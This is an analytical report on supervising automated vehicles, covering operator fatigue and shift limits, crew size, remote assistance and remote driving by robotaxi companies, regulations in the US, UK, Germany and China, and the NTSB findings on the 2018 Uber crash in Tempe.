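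Shorter watches need not add much break time. Breaks take up 11% of the time with 15 minutes off after every two hours and 14% with five minutes off after every 30, a difference of about 15 minutes over an eight-hour shift. Five minutes may not be long enough to restore attention, because Mackworth's breaks lasted half an hour. A robotaxi also has to finish its ride before the operator can rest. Even so, a half-hour watch is a better starting point than a two-hour one, and the company can lengthen it if takeovers and recordings show no decline.

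For total hours, AVSC recommends a written limit that covers supervising, manual driving and work outside the vehicle. It says there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers and points to American rules for other transport workers:

| Worker | Limit |
|---|---|
| Airline pilot | 8 or 9 hours of flight time, depending on when duty starts |
| Air traffic controller | 10 hours of work |
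| Bus driver | 10 hours of driving |
| Truck driver | 11 hours of driving |
| Railway employee moving trains | 12 hours |

The hours limits for truck and bus drivers are poor models for robotaxi operators, because people who drive for 11 hours have steering to keep them occupied. A limit of eight hours on duty seems safer, with a good part of that time spent on briefings, manual driving and breaks. This limit is also a judgement, and experiments of an hour or less can't show whether it is right.

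Neither AVSC nor the 2023 UK code sets a specific limit for night work. Favaro and colleagues distinguish fatigue caused by lack of sleep from fatigue caused by the task, and note that the two can add up. An operator watching an empty street at 4 a.m. is likely to have both. Vigilance can also fall before a person feels sleepy, so asking operators whether they are fit to continue will miss some who aren't. Night shifts should therefore be shorter. The aviation rule is a useful precedent because it depends on when the duty period begins.

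### One operator or two

AVSC recommends at least two people on board during early testing, so one can watch the road while the other takes notes, checks the system and talks to the control room. The UK code suggests a back-up operator to reduce fatigue. Companies have a financial reason to drop the second person as the software improves, and Uber did so before its fatal crash in 2018.

Two watchers could catch many more errors than one. If each misses 10% of dangerous errors and their lapses are independent, both miss only 1%. But their lapses will often coincide, since they watch the same dull road and may each rely on the other. If the second person misses half of the errors that the first one misses, 5% still get through. A co-driver who is typing notes will miss more, and one without a brake pedal has to shout a warning, which uses up part of the time budget.

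The usual practice of cutting the crew as the software matures also fits poorly with the vigilance evidence. Early on, frequent errors keep the operator busy and awake, and the second person mainly reduces their workload. AVSC itself recognises that the operator is more likely to stop watching later, when errors are rare. A second trained operator can then provide relief. If the two swap seats every half hour at a safe stopping place, each gets the kind of break that helped Mackworth's watchers, and the car stays in service. A company that can't afford two operators per car can run fewer cars.

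### Waymo's fatigue programme

Waymo published its own approach to managing operator fatigue in 2022. Favaro and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company tries to prevent fatigue, monitors operators for it and responds when it appears. They group twenty countermeasures under five headings: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time vigilance assessment, supplemental engagement and adaptive scheduling. The approach is based on Waymo's test operations with cars; trucks have separate federal rules on driver fatigue.

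The programme's tools include fatigue surveys, drowsiness ratings by observers and interactive mental tasks in the car. The mental tasks conflict with AVSC's preference for limiting everything that isn't part of the job. They fit the underload explanation of the vigilance decrement and so suit dull roads better than busy ones, so the company has to decide when a task may start.

The programme mainly addresses unintended fatigue. Stopping an operator who chooses to read messages requires a phone ban and a supervisor who enforces it. In Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), Favaro also said that cameras can help but that technology alone is not the solution. This is right, because cameras can't change an operator's schedule.

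In *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?*, Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues describe fatigue risk management systems as a data-driven way of managing fatigue that accounts for sleep and working time. This makes more sense than a fixed timetable, because two operators on the same shift may have slept very differently. It also requires honest reporting. Waymo says that more than ten years of testing support its framework, but this is its assessment of its own programme. A smaller developer can copy the framework's five headings without knowing which of the twenty countermeasures are most effective.

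### What operators say about the job

Between March and July 2022, Chu and colleagues interviewed people in China who had worked as on-board operators for six months to five and a half years. Nine had since left the job, and 11 had worked for more than one developer. The researchers sought out people from different companies, so these figures aren't turnover rates, but a company should expect to train replacements regularly.

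The drivers said they had few opportunities for personal growth and felt marginal to the industry. Chu and colleagues concluded that the drivers were forced to take on risks created by the people who wrote the software. They cite an earlier study of Helsinki's automated metro, which found that drivers' work combined monotonous routine with risky decisions in exceptional situations. Boredom therefore also affects operators of other automated vehicles, and better hiring won't remove it.

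The interviews also revealed a tension between companies and drivers over when to take control. If the operator brakes early, the engineers don't learn what the car would have done, but waiting puts the operator at risk. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* relays a 2024 Business Insider report on Project Rodeo, a team Tesla trained to push its software to the limit, in this case a crash.

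Telling operators to wait a little longer before intervening uses up much of the safety margin. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stop at 40 mph, an operator has 1.7 seconds after the car misses its usual braking point. If the company wants them to give the car one more second, they have 0.7 left. Developers can get much of the same information by letting the operator intervene early and then simulating from the recorded data what the car would have done. The simulation may be wrong about how others would have reacted, but that error wouldn't injure anyone.

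Responsibility was unclear to the drivers too, and the researchers report that the drivers' work involved moral dilemmas. The UK code can create this kind of confusion because it makes the safety driver responsible for safe operation in both manual and automated mode, while responsibility for a safe trial always rests with the organiser. Both statements are reasonable, but an operator needs to know before the shift whether an early takeover will count against them. The employer should put in writing that it won't, and should not base bonuses on takeover counts.

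### What California, Texas and Britain require

California's vehicle code requires the test driver of an automated driving system to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take manual control immediately. A company needs a different permit to test with nobody in that seat. The state's regulations have also long required developers to train their test drivers and check their driving records. These rules apply to Level 3 to 5 systems. Someone supervising a Level 2 system is legally the driver, even if a robotaxi company pays them.

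Texas has allowed automated vehicles to run without a human on board since 2017. It lets the company decide whether to add an employee, where that person sits and how much training they get. The state's newer requirements apply to the driverless vehicle, such as its ability to reach a minimal risk condition, and to its operator's plans. Tesla could therefore put a monitor in the passenger seat in Austin, an arrangement that would not satisfy California's rule for test drivers.

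British law requires trials to have a safety driver who is "ready, able and willing" to resume control, according to the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Under the 2023 code, this person may be outside the vehicle but must have a full view of the road ahead. On public roads, they need more than an emergency stop. Elsewhere, the code accepts an emergency stop alone as a minimum, but only if the vehicle can't exceed 15 mph.

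A newer British standard, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), covers trials with an operator inside the vehicle who can intervene immediately. The developer's safety case must include assurance that the operator's override is reliable, including in an emergency. This requirement is more useful than a rule about seats because it applies whether the control is a wheel, a hand-held controller or a button.

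According to Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026), a pilot scheme whose rules took effect on 15 May 2026 provides the first lawful route to fully driverless commercial service in Great Britain. A company with a permit may still want an employee in the car for the first months. If that employee is there in case the software makes a dangerous error, they need the same training, breaks and controls as a test driver, whether or not the permit mentions them.

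## Supervising from a distance

A supervisor who is not in the car relies on a network both to see what is happening and to act. People who work remotely may have one of three jobs. A remote watcher follows the car on a screen the whole time and can stop it. A remote assistant responds only when a car requests help. A remote driver controls the car directly.

The remote watcher's job is the closest to an on-board safety operator's. Draft rules that the California DMV (2026) published in January mention a remote operator who continuously supervises a test vehicle. But none of the seven American companies that answered Senator Markey's questions in early 2026 asked its remote staff to spot errors that the car hadn't flagged. Aurora (2026) wrote that its specialists respond when a truck sends a request for support. Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software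 assigns it to them. Zoox said its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car requests help.

### Errors that the car does not report

If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it has no reason to ask for help, so a remote assistant never learns of the error. An on-board operator can catch it because they are watching anyway. For a company that relies on remote assistance alone,

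catch rate ≤ share of dangerous errors the car flags × share of those that staff correct in time

If a car flags 60% of its dangerous errors and remote staff resolve 99% of those, they catch about 59% of the total. Even perfect staff could catch only the 60% that the car flags. Waymo accepts this limit and told Senator Markey that it doesn't design help requests for avoiding collisions in real time.

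A request for help can also introduce an error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after repeated incidents with school buses.

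*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice is a path, because the car can check the path against what its sensors detect and refuse if a cyclist is in the way. But when a car asks a question because it is unsure, it can't check the answer in the same way. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, since the assistant worked in Michigan and a short delay would not hide a bus in plain view. A better precaution would be to have a second assistant confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a possible school bus, which would only add a few seconds to the car's wait.

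### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The table combines the companies' letters with the delay figures that some of them later gave Markey's office. The delays are one-way.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Delay | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Suggest a driving choice or approve the car's |
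| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Advise, change the path, nudge the car; drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Advise and suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt the car to move at 2 mph |
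| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

Waymo told Markey that its assistants return to a general pool after giving information or advice, which the ADS may use or reject. The ADS often resolves the problem before the assistant answers. Waymo has also built a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road from the adjacent lane. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo said in February that nobody had used this tool outside training.

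Tesla gives its staff more authority. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, or change its route. As a last resort, they may drive it directly, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets a remote driver move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field employee or first responder. That is a benefit, since Cruise's field staff took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the San Francisco crash.

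Only Waymo uses staff overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence. Waymo also trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for a team in the United States. Markey's office objects to both the distance and the licences. The distance adds a delay of a tenth of a second, which matters little for advice that takes seconds to prepare. The concern about licences is stronger, because an assistant may have to interpret an unusual sign or signal that the car didn't understand. Testing assistants on American road rules would address this more directly than restricting where they work.

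Working hours also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks. May Mobility's staff get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. Remote assistants depend less on sustained vigilance than remote watchers do, because requests alert them when they need to look. Even so, 12 hours is a long shift for someone whose judgement may affect what a truck does at night.

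### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies declined to say how often remote staff help their cars. May Mobility said that its rate was changing quickly and that the companies' figures would not be comparable. Waymo said the data would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and Tesla also cited trade secrets. Nuro said it left out details for security, privacy and confidentiality reasons. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, gave WIRED a different explanation, according to Futurism. She thinks the figures would show how far the companies are from true autonomy.

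May Mobility has a point that companies' rates of requests for remote help are hard to compare. A car may request help often because it drives poorly or because it is good at detecting situations it can't handle, and a public ranking could push companies to make their cars request help less. These problems don't justify withholding the figures from regulators, who could also record what the car was doing when it requested help and how each request ended.

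Waymo's published figures allow only a loose estimate of how often its vehicles request help. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time and over four million miles driven a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's work. If a request takes 30 seconds, an assistant who never pauses can answer 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate must be lower, because nobody works without a pause, but it could be one in ten miles or one in several hundred.

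### How many vehicles one person can handle

Waymo refused to disclose its ratio of operators to vehicles, but 70 assistants for a fleet of 3,000 comes to about 43 vehicles each. Nobody at Waymo watches 43 cars at once, so Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) is misleading when it describes the assistants as "overseeing" the fleet. How long a car waits for an answer is a more useful measure of remote assistance than this ratio.

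Suppose each car asks for help once an hour at random, and an answer takes a minute on average. If one assistant is busy for a share ρ of the time, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes

With 20 cars, the assistant is busy a third of the time and a car waits 30 seconds on average. With 40 cars, the average wait is two minutes. If two assistants share a queue from 80 cars, still 40 each, the wait falls to about 48 seconds. A large pool can therefore handle more cars per assistant than a small one for the same wait.

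This assumes that the cars request help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped on the roads, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If 500 cars request help at once, 70 assistants spending a minute on each will take about seven minutes to reach the last one. Zoox says it can transfer sessions to another centre, call in more staff or reduce the number of cars in service. These measures work well when requests rise gradually, but a car already waiting in a junction needs an answer sooner.

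A remote watcher can handle far fewer vehicles. Suppose a watcher looks at each of three cars in turn for two seconds and needs one second to respond, and network delay adds 0.3 seconds. The earlier stalled-truck example allowed 2.1 seconds in total, which leaves 0.8 seconds for the watcher to look at the right screen. The watcher will look in time only if the problem starts while that car is on view or in the 0.8 seconds before. That is at most 2.8 seconds of every six-second cycle, or 47%. With ten cars, the figure is 14%.

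The calculation is a best case because it assumes that the watcher recognises every error immediately. A separate program could help by alerting the watcher when a car crosses the centre line or stops on railway tracks, as long as it doesn't rely on the same perception software as the car. A developer who wants remote watching to replace an on-board operator should start with one watcher per car, then measure what happens when the watcher is given a second car.

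### How far a car travels during the delay

The camera picture takes time to reach the operator, and the command takes time to travel back, so a delay of 150 milliseconds each way adds up to about 0.3 seconds. The table shows how far a car travels in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time.

| Total delay | 10 mph | 25 mph | 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 1.3 m | 3.4 m | 5.4 m |
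| 0.5 seconds | 2.2 m | 5.6 m | 8.9 m |
| 1 second | 4.5 m | 11.2 m | 17.9 m |

A remote driver who has a half-second delay, responds in one second and brakes hard at 7 m/s² needs a total of about 8 metres to stop from 10 mph and 50 metres from 40 mph. Someone on board who responded equally fast would stop from 40 mph in 41 metres.

Delay is worse when a remote supervisor waits for proof of an error before acting. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stop at 25 mph, a supervisor has 1.1 seconds to notice and respond after the car misses its usual braking point. A half-second delay leaves 0.6 seconds, which is too little for nearly anyone. A remote stop button is still useful for a car that is behaving oddly at low speed or has already stopped, but it can't replace an on-board brake in fast traffic.

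Delayed video also makes steering harder, because the remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago. By the time the video shows the car pointing the right way, the car has already turned too far. If the driver then overcorrects, the car may weave.

There is little experimental evidence on what delay is acceptable. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but does not specify whether that is one-way or round-trip. If it is round-trip, a link with Waymo's median delay in the United States would reach 300 milliseconds, though Waymo's staff don't use their links for driving. Markey's office found no research that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

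Whoever sets a limit should base it on the slowest connections, not the average or median. May Mobility's worst figure is at least three and a half times its usual one, and a remote driver can't know in advance when the network will slow down.

### Three crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported at least three crashes in which a remote employee was driving. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the company's accounts of the first two. In July 2025, a remote driver took over a car that had stopped on the right side of a street, turned left across the road, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at about 8 mph. In January 2026, a remote driver took over another stopped car, went straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. A safety monitor was on board both times, and Tesla reported no injuries in either crash.

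The third crash was in Houston in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes how a car got stuck in a dead-end street. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while the remote operator was still trying to recover it.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. This is true by definition, since companies don't file crash reports for successful interventions. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many times its staff drove a car remotely. Markey had asked each company about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla didn't answer this question in its letter of 26 March 2026, although both Austin crashes had already happened.

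The causes are also uncertain, because Tesla has not published its network delay. At 9 mph, a car travels 2 metres during a half-second delay, which could explain why the January driver hit a barricade, but so could misjudging the gap. A remote driver has to estimate the car's width and the height of a kerb from camera images, and can't feel the first bump as someone on board would, only see the picture tilt.

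Remote drivers also see nothing of the trip before they connect. In the takeover studies described earlier, drivers sitting in the car took 2.72 seconds on average to make a first input. Even if a remote driver matched this, a half-second delay would bring the total to 3.2 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels 58 metres. Tesla sensibly has its staff begin direct driving only when the car is stationary. In both Austin crashes the car had stopped first, so the remote drivers didn't have to take over in moving traffic, but they may still not have understood the space around the car. Companies should require remote drivers to check every camera view before moving the car, and should not judge them on how quickly they start.

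The safety monitors might have prevented these crashes. At 8 mph, a monitor who responds in one second and can make the car brake hard needs about 4.5 metres to stop it. But a monitor who has just asked for help may assume the remote driver knows what they are doing. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places both monitors behind the wheel, but Tesla's accounts don't specify where they sat, and in July 2025 monitors in Austin normally rode in the front passenger seat.

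An employee was already in the car. A monitor in the driver's seat could have driven past the obstacle, and one sitting elsewhere could have moved to the driver's seat first if both doors opened onto a safe place. That would have avoided the delay and given the driver a direct view. Remote driving makes more sense when the car is empty or getting out is dangerous. When a monitor stays on board, the company should tell them to keep watching and to stop the car if the remote driver makes a mistake.

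Tesla's speed limit makes collisions less harmful but doesn't prevent them. At 10 mph a car has 16% of the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, but it can still badly injure someone on the pavement. Waymo's tool is more cautious because it limits both speed and steering. The Houston crash shows that even at 2 mph, a remote driver can hit something the cameras don't reveal.

### Lost connections and collisions

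A car that is watched or driven remotely should receive a regular signal from the control centre and stop or pull over by itself if the signal disappears, since a stop command can't reach it without a connection. This works like a dead man's control, except that it responds to a lost connection instead of an incapacitated driver. If the car waits one second before reacting, it travels 17.9 metres unsupervised at 40 mph, but if it waits only a tenth of a second, it will stop for even brief interruptions and may get hit from behind.

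Companies that use remote assistance say their vehicles can reach safety without it. Aurora's truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no specialist answered. According to Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a robotaxi with connection problems flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place.

Such plans only partly support the view of Markey's office that the cars depend on remote staff. A car that can always pull over by itself doesn't need the network to avoid a crash, though it may need it to finish the trip. The difficult case is a car that stops because its software can't handle a situation and then loses its connection. Remote staff can't help it, and it may not be able to reach the kerb by itself. A large power cut could cause both problems at once by switching off traffic signals and disrupting the phone network.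 The company then needs crews who can reach the cars, since more remote staff won't help.

Remote staff can often help more after a collision than before one. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

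Waymo told Markey that its ADS is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a human. Cruise's car was doing the same when it dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. Tesla's plan is safer in this respect, because its cars are meant to stay still until field staff or first responders have finished investigating the scene. The car in Santa Monica waited for directions, so Waymo's general description may leave out exceptions. A company should state any exceptions clearly in its procedures.

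### Rules for remote staff

Germany's rules for remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 and run for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The ordinance, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), makes the remote driver the legal driver. The driver must be physically in Germany, be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper and have held a suitable European licence for three years. Training must cover network delay, video faults and the sickness that screens can cause. The authorities approve each operating area and may require a safety driver on board for a time.

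The German ordinance defines delay as the distance in metres that the vehicle travels without the remote driver's control. This is a better basis for a limit than milliseconds because it accounts for speed. Under a hypothetical limit of 2 metres, a vehicle could travel at about 9 mph with a half-second delay and about 22 mph with a 0.2-second delay.

A separate German law on autonomous vehicles, passed in 2021, requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but does not have to drive it. Britain's 2023 code for trials puts more emphasis on watching, even when the safety driver is outside the vehicle.

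Guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. This ratio is easy to inspect, but its effect on safety is hard to judge unless the rules also specify whether the operator watches the cars or waits for requests. By the calculation above, an operator dividing their attention equally among three cars would still miss many sudden errors. The draft Chinese standard mentioned earlier relies on the ADS when remote assistance fails.

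| Place | Who may do the job | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, remote driving | Trained employee, at least 21, in Germany | Full responsibility as the driver, in an approved area |
| Germany, autonomous vehicles | Technical supervisor | Power to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres |
| Britain, trials under the 2023 code | Safety driver inside or outside the vehicle | Full view of the road and, on public roads, more than an emergency stop |
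| China, 2023 guidelines | Remote safety operator | At least one for every three fully driverless taxis |
| California, 2026 | Remote drivers and assistants who meet licence and training standards | A way for a remote operator to immobilise the vehicle |

California approved its new rules on 28 April 2026. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that they set licence and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Under a 2024 state law, a remote operator must be able to immobilise a vehicle, and companies must keep an emergency line for first responders. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* adds that companies have 30 seconds to respond to first responders' calls. The time limit tests whether companies have enough staff on duty, but a quick answer helps little if the employee has no authority to move the car.

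The United States has no federal standards for remote operators of self-driving vehicles. Senator Edward J. Markey has called on NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill to restrict how companies use them. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA proposes that regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. This list would also be a good start for any company's procedures, since it separates permission to advise from permission to drive.

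California's new reports will supply some of the information that the companies left out of their answers to Markey. Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in an active lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it, including how many minutes it stood there. But this requirement doesn't cover cases like the one in Austin, where the car correctly stopped for a school bus, then started moving again because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

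## The Tempe crash of 2018 and who answers when supervision fails

A safety driver in the car can see the road directly and brake without relying on a network. Rafaela Vasquez was in that position at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, when the Uber test car she was supervising killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) calls the crash the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car, though the car was a prototype that still relied on a person to catch its errors.

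Uber's self-driving unit had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

### The last six seconds

The car's logs and the cabin video give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
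|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | Vasquez looks down toward the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
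| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | 43 mph | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The software sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
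| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 mph | Vasquez brakes |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and earlier positions, but NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history, and usually assumed that the object was standing still. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to calculate a path, it assumed that she would continue along the lane she was in.

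Even the correct label might not have solved the problem, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it had continuously tracked the person as a pedestrian. But the software did not have to identify Herzberg to avoid her, only to detect that something was moving toward the car's lane, and its sensors had been picking up that movement for several seconds.

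### How much time Vasquez had

Four nights after the crash, police returned with the same car and an officer dressed like Herzberg. Another officer, driving at 5 mph, could see her from 194 metres away. That distance overestimates how far away an unwarned driver would notice her, because the officer knew where to look. But the NTSB found that street lights lit Herzberg's path and nothing blocked the view from Vasquez's seat during the last 5.6 seconds. The road was much brighter than it looks in the car's video, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact.

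Even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still leaving a bend. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit her. Tests showed that the car could brake there at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked this hard within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time. Overall, it estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

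The figure of 1.9 seconds understates how long the driver could have waited before braking. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. The stopping-distance formula gives about 22 metres, so the driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds after the bend. That is just enough time for someone with the slow 2.5-second response used in earlier examples.

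Vasquez was looking down for nearly all of this time, so she did not use it. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

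She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her in the preceding 19 minutes.

An attention monitor might have helped, depending on its time limit. If an alarm had sounded after three seconds of looking down, Vasquez would have had about 1.7 seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake, which is short but possible. A five-second limit would have triggered the alarm just as she looked up anyway. Either limit might have helped more earlier in the trip, by making it hard to follow a television programme.

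### How each safeguard failed

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically for pedestrians. It worked when a person drove, but switched off when Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber solved both within nine months of the crash.

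Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. In 17 of 20 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

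Uber's software limited its own emergency braking to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If a hazard called for more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The design depended on the operator to act during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

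Uber said it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. This gives the concern some basis, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

Removing the one-second wait would have achieved little by itself. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because Uber's limits made the deceleration build slowly. Uber later let deceleration increase by 20 m/s² each second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Braking earlier would also have delayed the car slightly, which might have given Herzberg time to get clear.

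The operator mattered more because the car had so little automatic protection, but Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Previously, one person watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. A second person with a laptop might not have noticed Herzberg in time, but few people would watch television for 40 minutes beside a colleague when their employer encourages staff to report one another.

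Uber banned operators from using their phones and had a camera pointing at them, so it could have used the recordings to enforce the ban, but managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had used their phones. Uber's policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding 18 people with so little checking should have made managers suspect there were more.

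Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched her recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. She had also received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but it was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't show whether an operator is watching the road.

Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, without experience in safety management, and so was responsible both for running the test programme and for judging whether it was too dangerous. Uber also enforced its existing rules weakly. It required drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but never tested Vasquez, even on the night of the crash. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her, so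 the missing tests did not cause the crash, but they show how poorly Uber managed safety.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ...". It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

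The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but this is only part of the explanation. The programme started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached public roads, so boredom during that drive can't explain why she started it. Still, her earlier trips may well have taught her that she could get away with it.

The board recommended that NHTSA require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that it evaluate whether each plan includes adequate safeguards, such as monitoring the operator. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application that addresses operator inattention, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. Arizona's existing rules required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car. When an operator was on board, the state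 relied on that person as a safeguard without checking whether the company made the safeguard effective.

NHTSA declined, saying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to promote safety (NHTSA, 2020). The lack of agreement has some merit as an objection for driving software, since nobody had a standard test for whether it detects hazards well enough, but a regulator doesn't need industry consensus to ask how often a company reviews its cabin video.

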